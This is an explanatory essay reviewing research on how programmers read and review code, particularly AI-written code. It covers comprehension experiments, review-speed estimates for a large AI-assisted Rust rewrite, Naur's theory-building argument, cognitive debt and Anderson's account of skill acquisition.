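The study is weak evidence that practice in reviewing helps a reviewer more than practice in programming. Of the 50 participants, 47 programmed at least once a week, so the study could hardly detect the effect of programming less often. Only 32 reviewed that often, so an effect of reviewing practice was easier to detect. People who reviewed often also tended to program often, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Many participants also dropped out before the end, and they had less reviewing practice on average than those who stayed.

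These experiments also don't test whether familiarity with the program helps. None of Baum's participants had contributed to the text editor, and Fregnan's team wrote new code so that nobody would know it. The evidence that familiarity matters comes mainly from workplaces. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite research in which developers took up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. They think even experienced programmers need this time to learn the patterns of the new code and organisation. If so, being good at reading code in general is not enough to review well.

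The study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues can't show how much of the reviewers' skill came from writing code, because none of the reviewers were novices. Of the eight who gave details of their background, seven programmed daily and the other weekly. The least experienced had programmed for three years and reviewed for two, yet people at his company had recommended him as a great reviewer. Another reported 16 years of reviewing and only 14 of programming. It may not take decades to earn a reputation as a good reviewer, but both of these men also programmed every day.

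## What changes for the reader when AI wrote the code

In the experiments by Baum and Fregnan, reviewers looked for defects in code that people had written. Reviewers of AI-written code also rely on names, comments, familiar patterns, an explanation of the purpose, and a manageable amount of code. AI authorship affects all of these, but researchers have measured only some of the effects. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. He draws on psychology and how language models work, and presents no new data.

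### Names and comments

A coding agent can rename a function throughout a program in moments, so AI-written code may have fewer outdated names that act as false beacons. But a language model writes the name, the comments and the logic in response to the same request. If someone asks it for the highest temperature in a list, it will probably choose a name like `warmest` whether or not the logic handles negative numbers. A reader can then learn from the name what someone asked for, but little about whether the code does it. Human authors also name functions after what they hope to achieve, so AI-written code differs in degree at most. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often names in AI-written code mislead readers.

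There is better evidence that comments influence people. Li, Treude and Turel (2026), in *Do comments and expertise still matter?*, gave each of 173 programmers one of five JavaScript puzzles to try alone for up to ten minutes. The programmers then saw a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked in their own answer. The researchers measured how closely each final answer matched the AI's code, ignoring comments.

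People who saw comments used more of the code (a coefficient of 0.336 on a combined scale of similarity, p = 0.027). Expertise made no significant difference to how much of the code people used, and comments influenced experts about as much as they influenced novices. But every solution was correct, so using it was sensible, and the experiment doesn't show that comments lead people to accept bad code. Experts might have been more selective if some solutions had been wrong. Also, half of the participants had programmed for three years or less.

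Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code, while experts may take them as a sign of quality. They cite research by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made code seem easier to read. That could be a problem for reviewers, because a language model can easily comment every line.

### Conventional code that does the wrong thing

Suppose someone wants a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. Given "star" and "pool", it should return "loop" and "rats". This Python function closely resembles one that a language model wrote:

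```
def reverse_words(words):
    # turn each word round
    flipped = [w[::-1] for w in words]
    # put them in alphabetical order
    flipped.sort()
    # turn each word round again
    return [w[::-1] for w in flipped]
```

The expression `w[::-1]` means the word `w` spelled backwards. The function reverses each word, sorts the results, and then reverses each one back, so it returns "pool" and "star". Every line is good Python and every comment is true. A reader has to compare the code with the request to see that the last step is a mistake.

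*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 32 students who had completed only one introductory programming course. Each student did five tasks. In each task, students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. Then they read a version written by Code Llama, an early coding model, and predicted what that version would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the versions had bugs, and the researchers told the students that the code might be wrong.

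The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. They also did significantly worse when the code was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the answer the description called for at least once when the code would have returned something else. Only three said they had made mistakes because they assumed the code worked.

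Zi and colleagues blame automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. But their experiment included no human-written code, so it can't show that the students would have been more careful with a classmate's function. Hansen's participants made a similar mistake when they trusted the names `add_1` and `twice`. The task also explains part of the gap in marks between correct and faulty code, since a student could get full marks on a correct function by repeating the answers from the description.

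Spinellis thinks faults in AI-written code are especially hard to see. A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, so even its faulty code tends to look right. A tired or confused person makes many other kinds of mistakes, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. This is plausible, but it needs testing. AI developers now also train models on whether the models' code passes tests, which should remove many faults. The remaining faults may be harder to spot because they are the ones the tests missed.

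*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three language models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human-written code. It also had more unused constructs, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems. Simpler code should be easier to read, but unused constructs break the rule of discourse that code contains nothing useless, so a reader may waste time looking for their purpose. Readers may also pay less attention to each successive copy of repeated code, as they did in the eye-tracking study of repeated structures.

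*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews earlier studies and lists functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, among the most frequently reported. Newer models have since overtaken the ones the survey covers, so the proportions of different bugs have probably changed.

### Constructs the reader would not have used

Code Llama mostly wrote the kind of compact Python that professionals use, which caused trouble for beginners. Of Zi's 32 students, 18 said the code contained language features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, and 13 didn't understand some of the built-in functions. An expert might read a line in which a function calls itself as one familiar chunk, but one student thought such a call was probably wrong and predicted errors for every input.

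Before AI, beginners' own programs mostly contained constructs they already knew or had looked up. Now beginners can be responsible for code well beyond their reading ability. Experienced programmers who ask for code in an unfamiliar language are in a similar position, although they already know many of the plans and only have to learn how the new language expresses them. Zi's study did not test professionals or the effect of repeated exposure, and some of these difficulties might disappear after a few weeks of reading such code.

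### Nobody to ask about the intention

The reviewers in Wurzel Gonçalves's study usually began by finding out what problem the code's author was trying to solve, sometimes by asking the author in person. With AI-written code, the person who submits the change may be unable to explain it. The reviewer can ask a language model why a line is there and will get a fluent answer, but unless the model has a record of the original work, it has to infer the reason from the code, as a human reader would.

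The prompt can partly replace the missing explanation. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review Python files in which some passages were labelled as AI-written. The label included the supposed prompt, and 14 of the 32 used it. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it as documentation to help them understand the code, and two did both. But a prompt may describe what someone wanted without explaining why. One of the prompts was a request for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin, with no mention of what the program needed it for.

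Reviewers may also interpret strange code differently if they think an AI wrote it. One participant, a game developer, said that if a human had written something oddly complex, there was "probably a reason behind it", but the same code from an AI would just seem strange. A more suspicious reader might catch the kind of redundant code that Letovsky and Soloway's programmers overlooked, but might also dismiss a line that the program needs.

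Many practitioners say they miss having an accountable author. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. When AI had written the code, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, compared with 14.6% when a person had written it. For AI-written changes, respondents paid less attention to the author's track record and more to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. They were also more likely to check difficult logic by rewriting part of it themselves. If they do this in practice, some reviewers still write code to understand it.

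Spinellis argues that AI has removed a built-in check. Programmers who don't understand a piece of code usually find out when they try to change it and fail. Someone reviewing an AI's change that has already passed the automated tests gets no such warning. But reviewers never had that check, and the reviewers Wurzel Gonçalves studied could approve a change after a shallow reading. AI has instead removed the likelihood that at least the author understood the change.

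### What an AI label does

Labeling code as AI-written can affect reviewers even if the code is no different. Khojah's experiment used only human-written code from open-source projects, dating from before October 2021, when AI assistants were not yet widely available. The researchers added some faults, then labeled each passage as AI-written for some participants and not for others.

An eye tracker showed that participants spent longer looking at labelled passages. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a more complex 25-line passage. There was little difference on very short passages. But participants' eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The study did not score who found the faults, so it isn't clear whether the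 extra time helped.

Twelve participants said the label changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. The other 20 said they judged all the code by the same standards.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, measured whether people made the right decision. They asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Each revision was labelled as suggested by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what people decided, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

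Two smaller studies found that labelling code as machine-written had some effect on reviewers. Huang's team told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written each change, and the students accepted slightly fewer of the changes attributed to a machine, according to a survey by Rahman and colleagues. That study predates modern coding models and concerned an automated repair tool. Tang's team had 28 people check and repair code that a language model had actually written. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably recognise AI-written code without being told, so the label gave them new information.

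Practitioners describe a much bigger difference. In Rahman's survey, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers may overstate what people do, even if they are sincere. Respondents were asked to compare the two kinds of code directly, which encourages them to report differences. Many of Khojah's participants also said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they took longer.

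Labeling code as AI-written will probably become less useful as AI writes more of it. A pull request can combine a human-written framework, AI-written functions and tests, and later repairs by a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a single label hides this mixture. At a company where AI writes over 90% of the code, the label also barely helps a reviewer decide where to look. Singh's results suggest that a warning about complex code might help more.

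### AI explanations as a reading aid

Reviewers can also use AI to help them read code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 computer science students and six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For half the pieces, the students could ask Google's Gemini anything they liked as they read. They then answered four comprehension questions without its help. The researchers had written the code themselves, so the study tested AI explanations, not AI-written code.

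The researchers measured mental effort by attaching a small motor to each student's arm or shoulder. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more of them. Responses were 11.2% slower when students had the AI, and still 6.9% slower during the questions, when they no longer had it. Yet the students didn't rate the tasks as significantly harder or easier.

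The students' comprehension scores were almost the same with AI (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). About half of the quizzes had perfect scores, so AI had little room to improve them. AI might help more in a large system, where much of the work is finding the relevant code. Extra effort isn't necessarily bad, since a student who compares an explanation with the code has more to think about than one who only reads the code.

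Some students made that comparison, especially on harder code. Others read the explanation instead of the code, and one "almost exclusively read the LLM output". Another said that reading the AI's long answers had made them miss vital information. Even with an accurate explanation, a reader might be like Fix's novices, who could describe a program's overall goals but not what each procedure contributed to them.

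Spinellis warns that readers may not notice such gaps. He cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they do. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of similar overconfidence with code. It reanalysed an earlier study of Java code and found that in 19.3% of cases, undergraduates said they understood a piece of code but answered at most one question about it correctly. They had no AI, so the illusion doesn't depend on it, though a fluent AI explanation could plausibly make it worse.

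### How long it would take to read everything

Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the translation took 11 days and produced over a million lines of Rust.

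The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's cites a study of code review at the technology company Cisco, in which engineers got the best results when they read about 300 lines an hour or fewer. The table shows how long one person would need at that speed and at a slightly faster one.

| Code to read | At 300 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The original program (535,496 lines) | 1,785 hours | 1,339 hours |
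| One million lines of the new program | 3,333 hours | 2,500 hours |

Even the lowest figure is more than 33 40-hour weeks of work. To read a million lines at 300 an hour in the same 11 days, a company would need 38 people reading eight hours a day. At its peak, the project produced about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one reviewer more than four hours to read at that rate.

These figures are only a rough guide. Speeds in the Cisco study varied enormously, and reviewers became much less effective after about an hour, so nobody could keep up the pace for eight hours a day. According to the study's own summary, published by CM Crossroads, it measured defects found per line of code. This differs from the share of defects found, because code with few defects scores low however well people read it. Repetitive code may also be quicker to read, and a reviewer of a translation can compare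 it with the original. But even if people could read ten times as fast, a million lines would take over 300 hours.

### Whether automated checks can replace reading

Sumner's project relied heavily on automated checks. Two "adversarial" reviews, presumably also by Claude given the speed, checked each set of changes before the system saved it. Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors that the Rust compiler found. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June 2026. According to Willison (2026), it starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

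This supports the argument that automated checks should replace line-by-line reading. Together, the checks could be imperfect and still be better than a person skimming a thousand files, since Baum's participants found only 35% of the defects in the larger changes. A team can rerun tests after every change without the fatigue that affects human readers. Machine-checked proof can go further. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and software checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for.

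Rahman's paper cites research showing that many pull requests by coding agents get no human review, and that when people do get involved, they often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code.

But a translation is an unusually good case for automated checks, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. With a new feature, someone has to decide what counts as correct, and they can get it wrong. Suppose the specification for `warmest` requires only that the result be at least as high as every temperature in the list. Given −8, −3 and −11, the faulty version returns 0, which meets the specification because it is higher than all three. The function meets the specification for every other list too, so software could check a valid proof of this even though the function is wrong.

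The specification should also require the result to be one of the temperatures in the list. If the list is empty, no result can meet that requirement. The function could then return nothing or report an error, and the right choice depends on how the rest of the program uses it.

AI reviewers face the same difficulty when the intention isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments that each used five Python functions, with one bug planted per function. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as the wrong rule for leap years, in every attempt. For bugs that depended on specialised knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, the AI reviewer raised a different concern and declared the function correct. A panel of four models from three families showed a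 similar range.

The same work compares AI review with written examples of correct behaviour that a computer can run as tests. Each example targeted the exact bug planted in the function, so the comparison shows how useful a specification is when its author already knows what might go wrong. Each experiment also used only five functions. Newer models may know more about specialised fields, but even a better reviewer can't reliably work out a business rule that nobody has written down.

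Practitioners surveyed for Dorner, Bauer and colleagues' *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried about having AI both write and review code, because the reviewing AI could miss errors made by the AI that wrote the code. Reviewing with a different model might help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Tests have a similar weakness when the AI that wrote the code also writes them. If it has misunderstood the discount rule, it may write a test confirming that customers at level 2 get no discount.

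Automated checks are also less suited to design questions, such as whether one part of a program should connect directly to the database. Teams can turn some of their design preferences into automated rules, but someone has to choose the rules and decide when to make an exception.

If teams stop reading most code, people will still need to read specifications and tests. These may be much shorter than the code, but their most important mistakes are often omissions. A reviewer could read every test for `warmest` and not notice that none uses a list of temperatures below zero, unless they already suspected the starting value might be a problem.

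## What programmers understand of code because they wrote it

The programmer who wrote `warmest` may remember testing it only on summer temperatures. A reviewer without that memory has to work out from the code that the starting value could cause trouble. The author's advantage is knowledge of one program rather than general skill, so someone who lets an agent write a program may know less about it without having become worse at reading code. Whether years of working this way also weaken the skill is a separate question.

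Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand their own code best, though it seems obvious that they do. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) looked through a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well participants understood code they had written themselves.

### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

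The best-known account of what programmers know about code they wrote is *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming mainly produces a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program itself is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the client-orders program could say what each part corresponds to in the business, why it takes the form it does, and how best to change the program if the business started to accept returns.

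Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can carry out. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to cover a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and written discussions of the design. But several of its major proposals made no use of facilities described at length in the documentation, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

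Naur thought no documentation could have prevented this. To fit a new feature into a program, a programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does. He believed that people can't write down rules for seeing such resemblances, just as they can't for recognising a face or a tune. He concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, and that a new team would do better to write a new program than to try to recover the theory from the documents.

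The compiler is a single case, and the programmers who wrote it had presumably also spent much longer with it. Naur's other example, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories, does a little better at separating the effect of writing a program from that of spending a long time with it. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since the design stage, but Naur doesn't say that they had written it. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and easily cleared up problems that defeated customers' programmers who had the documentation.

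He also thought newcomers could acquire a theory by working closely with people who already had it, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance. So in his view, people who didn't write a program can still come to understand it, but not from documents alone. A reviewer who regularly discusses changes with the people who wrote them might acquire much of the theory without writing the code.

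Naur probably underestimated how much of their knowledge programmers can write down. The programmer in Letovsky and Soloway's study who misused `NCHNGE` knew from the documentation what the variable held but not what it was for, which one more sentence would have explained. Some of what authors know is missing from the text only because nobody wrote it down.

Coding agents have revived the argument. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) disagrees with Naur, arguing that because agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) starts from the same limitation but concludes that, if Naur is right, the model can't learn the theory and the programmer has to carry all of it. But the paper also holds that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory. The forgetfulness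 of agents shows that they need a written theory, but it doesn't show that writing can capture everything the original programmers of Naur's compiler knew.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that was using AI to build a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

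She calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. She applies the term to a team, and no single person has to understand everything. She uses "intent debt" for a failure to write down the system's goals and the reasons behind it. "Comprehension debt" often refers to a gap in one person's understanding, though *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) applies it to student teams. That study drew on 621 diaries by 207 students, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), and found that some students accepted AI-written code without understanding how it worked or without checking it.

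*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. On this definition, a programmer who doesn't understand a throwaway prototype may have no debt. Likewise, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* points out that someone who delegates a lot can still have little debt if they check and explain the results, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt.

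Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Some described developers who couldn't explain a function they had added, even though it passed all its tests. Others expressed nostalgia for what one called the "understand-while-coding" era. But the researchers had searched for sources that discussed the problem and didn't count how often each complaint appeared, so the review can't show how common the problem is.

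Storey suggests that because writing code from scratch takes effort, people build at least a partial mental model as they go, even if the code is messy. Someone who accepts AI-written code may not build one.

### Finding errors in code written alone, with a model or not at all

Oertel and colleagues tested this explanation with 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers. They used three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They accepted a solution only when it passed their tests, and participants didn't yet know that they would be questioned about their understanding of it.

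Later in the same session, participants looked for mutations the researchers had planted in each piece of code, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. Each participant's own solutions contained four, and the unseen code, which came from a software library or a language model, contained five. Participants had the task description but couldn't run the code.

| | Written alone | Written with the chat model | Never seen |
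|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% (124 of 140) | 80% (112 of 140) | 66.9% (117 of 175) |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per mutation found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The modelled times allow for differences between people and tasks. All the differences between them were statistically significant, though the one between the two kinds of participants' own code only narrowly so (p = 0.043). Unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per mutation as self-written code. (The paper's figure of "268% longer" is a slip, and the sentence also has the two conditions the wrong way round.)

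The results support Storey's explanation, but people who had used the model kept most of their advantage over unseen code. They were only about nine seconds slower per mutation than with code they had written alone, while unseen code took them another 46 seconds. Asking for code, judging it and making it work evidently taught them a lot. The chat model, a version of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode turned off, was also fairly weak. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grades task, it failed on the first attempt all ten times, so participants often had to get involved. Someone whose agent gets everything right the first time may perform more like the participants did on code they had never seen.

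Participants produced a solution about ten minutes faster with the model, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. With the model, they then spent 30 seconds longer looking for mutations and missed 12 more of the 140. Whether the time saved justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

People who wrote the code themselves spent ten minutes, or 70%, longer on the task, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time rather than from the writing. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking people to study AI-written code for as long as they would have taken to write it.

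How people used the model also seemed to matter. In an unplanned analysis, participants took longer to find mutations if more of their final code came from the model or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. They took longest when they did both. However, people who found a task difficult may have been more likely to do both.

### Recognising code and knowing what it does

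Finding a mutation takes some understanding, but it can also depend on remembering the original line. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked separate questions about memory and understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a website for tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board with two moves per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

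The students then answered questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from any snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

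The biggest gap was in recognising snippets, where agent users did little better than the 50% they could have got by guessing. But the two snippets did the same thing, so this question has the same weakness as the early recall tests.

The gap in explaining what code was for is more worrying, since a reviewer needs to know this. Yet agent users were just as good as chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change, such as leaving the last row out of the loop that drew the board. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents learn how the website behaves without learning the code. The agent users also had more code to remember, with JavaScript files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, probably because they had completed more of the task.

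The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their websites, including a reset button and a new way to win. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Adding features comes closer to testing for what Naur called a theory, which a programmer needs above all for changing a program. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical analysis suggests that the agent users' better starting code helped them about as much as their weaker understanding hurt them. But the analysis rests on correlations, so it doesn't prove that weaker understanding made the code harder to extend.

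Comprehension varied with how students used the agent. Those who accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78%, while those who let edits through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The first group had also scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz, so the habit may not explain the difference. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%, and those who copied the requirements averaged 65%. These two groups had similar quiz scores, so prior knowledge is somewhat less likely to explain this gap. But only nine students wrote technical prompts and only seven approved files individually, and even those seven averaged less than the chatbot users.

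### Changing a program that somebody else wrote

Professionals more often modify an existing program than start a new one. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025, revised 2026), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues gave 15 graduate students a sports application of 3,818 lines. The students spent up to 30 minutes adding each of two features, one by themselves and the other with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

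With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the work in about half the time. But they scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it. This difference was far from statistically significant, and 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. One student passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 15 on the questions, so the correct code was poor evidence that the student understood it.

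All the students worked without Copilot first. They should have known the application better by the second half, but their scores didn't rise. Copilot may have kept them from learning more, or they may have been tired.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the application best while using Copilot with the other seven. The stronger group switched from writing or inserting code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, and the weaker group 2.3 times. The stronger students also spent more of their time writing code (21% against 11%) and less of it reading Copilot's responses (8% against 24%). So reading AI output doesn't seem to be enough to understand a program. Going back to the surrounding code may help people see how a change fits in, but people who already understand a program may also find it easier to check.

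A study of 21 people by Alakmeh's team, cited by Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. However, participants who let the AI steer them had trouble with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to new tasks.

### Typing, designing, making mistakes and remembering

Writing code involves several activities, and only some of them may help an author understand it. In the review by Tavantzis and colleagues, one practitioner recommended letting the agent suggest code while the programmer types it, to build a mental model through "muscle memory". Another suggested that pairs of developers retype complicated AI-written code and discuss it as they go. This may work, since typing slows people down and makes them look at every line. But none of these experiments included people who only retyped code, and people can copy a line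 without thinking about it.

There is a little more evidence for designing. In both the Java and the website experiments, participants who copied out the requirements tended to do worse, while those who wrote technical prompts tended to do better. A person who writes "keep the highest value so far, starting with the first temperature" has made the important decisions in `warmest`, even if a model writes every line. That person could also explain why the function doesn't start at zero, which is the kind of justification Naur expected from someone with a theory of the program.

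Making mistakes may help too. Five of Oertel's participants said they knew where to look for mutations because of errors they had made while programming. A person can learn this from a model's mistakes as well as their own, but only by finding out what went wrong. Some participants described repeatedly pasting error messages into a chat model without understanding the problem any better.

The experiments provide the most direct evidence about memory. Oertel's participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the mutations they found in self-written code (about 2.1 per person) and 34.3% of those they found in code they had produced with the model (about 1.1 per person). They found the rest by thinking about the code, about 1.4 per person in self-written code and 2.1 in code produced with the model, though in self-written code they had fewer left to find this way. Memory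 could therefore account for the whole advantage of writing the code without the model.

This kind of memory helps programmers less when they review their own work. The researchers planted the mutations after the participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the original line could see that it had changed. When programmers make the mistake themselves, the line they remember is already wrong, which fits Détienne's view that authors are especially likely to overlook errors. Remembering the original helps more when an agent edits a file the reviewer wrote earlier.

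People may also remember information better if they expect to need it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who handed part of a task to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when they knew about the test in advance. In both the Java and website experiments, participants were not told beforehand that they would face questions about their code. Developers who know they will have to maintain an agent's code might pay more attention to it.

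These experiments also tested people in the same session in which they produced the code, so they don't show how authors' advantage changes as memory fades. Authors may lose most of it after six months, or they may remember the reasons for their design long after they have forgotten the individual lines. The small tasks could also understate the value of authorship. Each Java task required a single method, so the description and the code contained nearly everything a reader needed. In a system the size of Naur's factory monitor, much more depends on decisions that no single file explains.

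### What general skill adds

General skill still matters when programmers know a program well. Oertel's participants rated their own programming proficiency on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 37% less time per mutation. Writing the code without the model reduced the time by only 22%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers assigned people to write with or without the model but could not assign their proficiency. People with more years of professional experience were slightly slower.

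Similarly, among the students who built websites, those who did better on the initial quiz understood their code better, whether they had used the agent or the chatbot. But with the agent, low scorers' websites were as accurate as high scorers', so no one could have told from the finished websites which students would be able to explain them. The quiz covered recall of syntax, general concepts, tracing code and writing code. Balepur and colleagues combined these into one score, so it isn't clear which of them helped the better students understand what the agent had written.

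## Does skill at writing code carry over to reading it?

The quiz that predicted how well students understood their own websites combined tracing and writing code into a single score. That makes sense if reading and writing draw on the same skill. The psychologist John Anderson argued that they are largely separate skills and practising one does little for the other. If he was right, people who mostly read AI-written code would lose little by not writing any, provided they practised reading. Otherwise, today's reviewers may owe much of their reading skill to years of writing code.

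### From facts to rules

*Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) describes how a beginner becomes fluent. At first the beginner has only facts, such as the fact that the function `LIST`, in the programming language LISP, puts its inputs into a list. People can use a fact for any purpose, but they use it slowly because they have to hold it in working memory while they work out how it applies to the problem. Beginners often start by finding a similar solved problem and imitating the solution.

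With practice, people compress the steps that worked into what Anderson calls a production, a rule of the form "if this is the goal and these conditions hold, do this". A production is quick to use and puts less strain on working memory, but because the goal is part of the rule, it doesn't help someone with a different goal.

One of Anderson's examples is this LISP expression:

```
(LIST (CAR '(A B)) '(B C))
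```

In LISP, a function's name comes first inside the brackets and its inputs follow. The quotation mark means the list after it is data. `CAR` returns the first item of a list.

Evaluating the expression is a small act of tracing that starts on the inside. The first item of `(A B)` is `A`, and the other input to `LIST` is `(B C)`. `LIST` puts the two together, so the answer is `(A (B C))`.

Someone writing the expression is given the lists `(A B)` and `(B C)` and has to write code that turns them into `(A (B C))`. The writer starts from the result, which is a list of two items, `A` and `(B C)`, so the outer function should be `LIST`. `CAR` will supply `A`, the first item of `(A B)`, and `(B C)` is already available. Unlike a reader, the writer also has to choose between `LIST` and similar functions such as `CONS`, which would produce `(A B C)`, without the inner brackets.

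Both people rely on the same fact about `LIST`, but practice turns it into a different production for each of them:

- Reading: if the goal is to evaluate `LIST` with two inputs, and the values of both are known, the answer is a list of those values.
- Writing: if the goal is to produce a list of two items, write `LIST`, then work out how to produce each item.

Using one of these rules does not strengthen the other. Psychologists call this the use-specificity of knowledge. Anderson admits that most people find it counterintuitive, and that college teaching is largely based on the opposite assumption.

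### Testing the theory with LISP

McKendree and Anderson gave students four days of intensive practice at evaluating LISP expressions. At the end of the first and fourth days, the students also composed a few expressions, which was the same kind of problem in reverse.

| | Day 1 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating: correct answers | 58% | 85% |
| Evaluating: average time | 18.2 s | 10.0 s |
| Composing: correct answers | 71% | 74% |

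The students became much better at reading expressions and hardly any better at writing them. Anderson contrasts this with an experiment on text editors, in which people who had learned one editor could use another almost as well as people who had two days' practice with it. The editors had different commands, but people made their edits in nearly the same way in both.

Even within reading, the benefits of practice were quite specific. The students saw some pairs of functions three times as often as others, although they saw each function equally often. They took 6.55 seconds on average to evaluate the common pairs and 8.61 seconds for the rare ones. Similarly, the chess players best recalled positions from openings they played.

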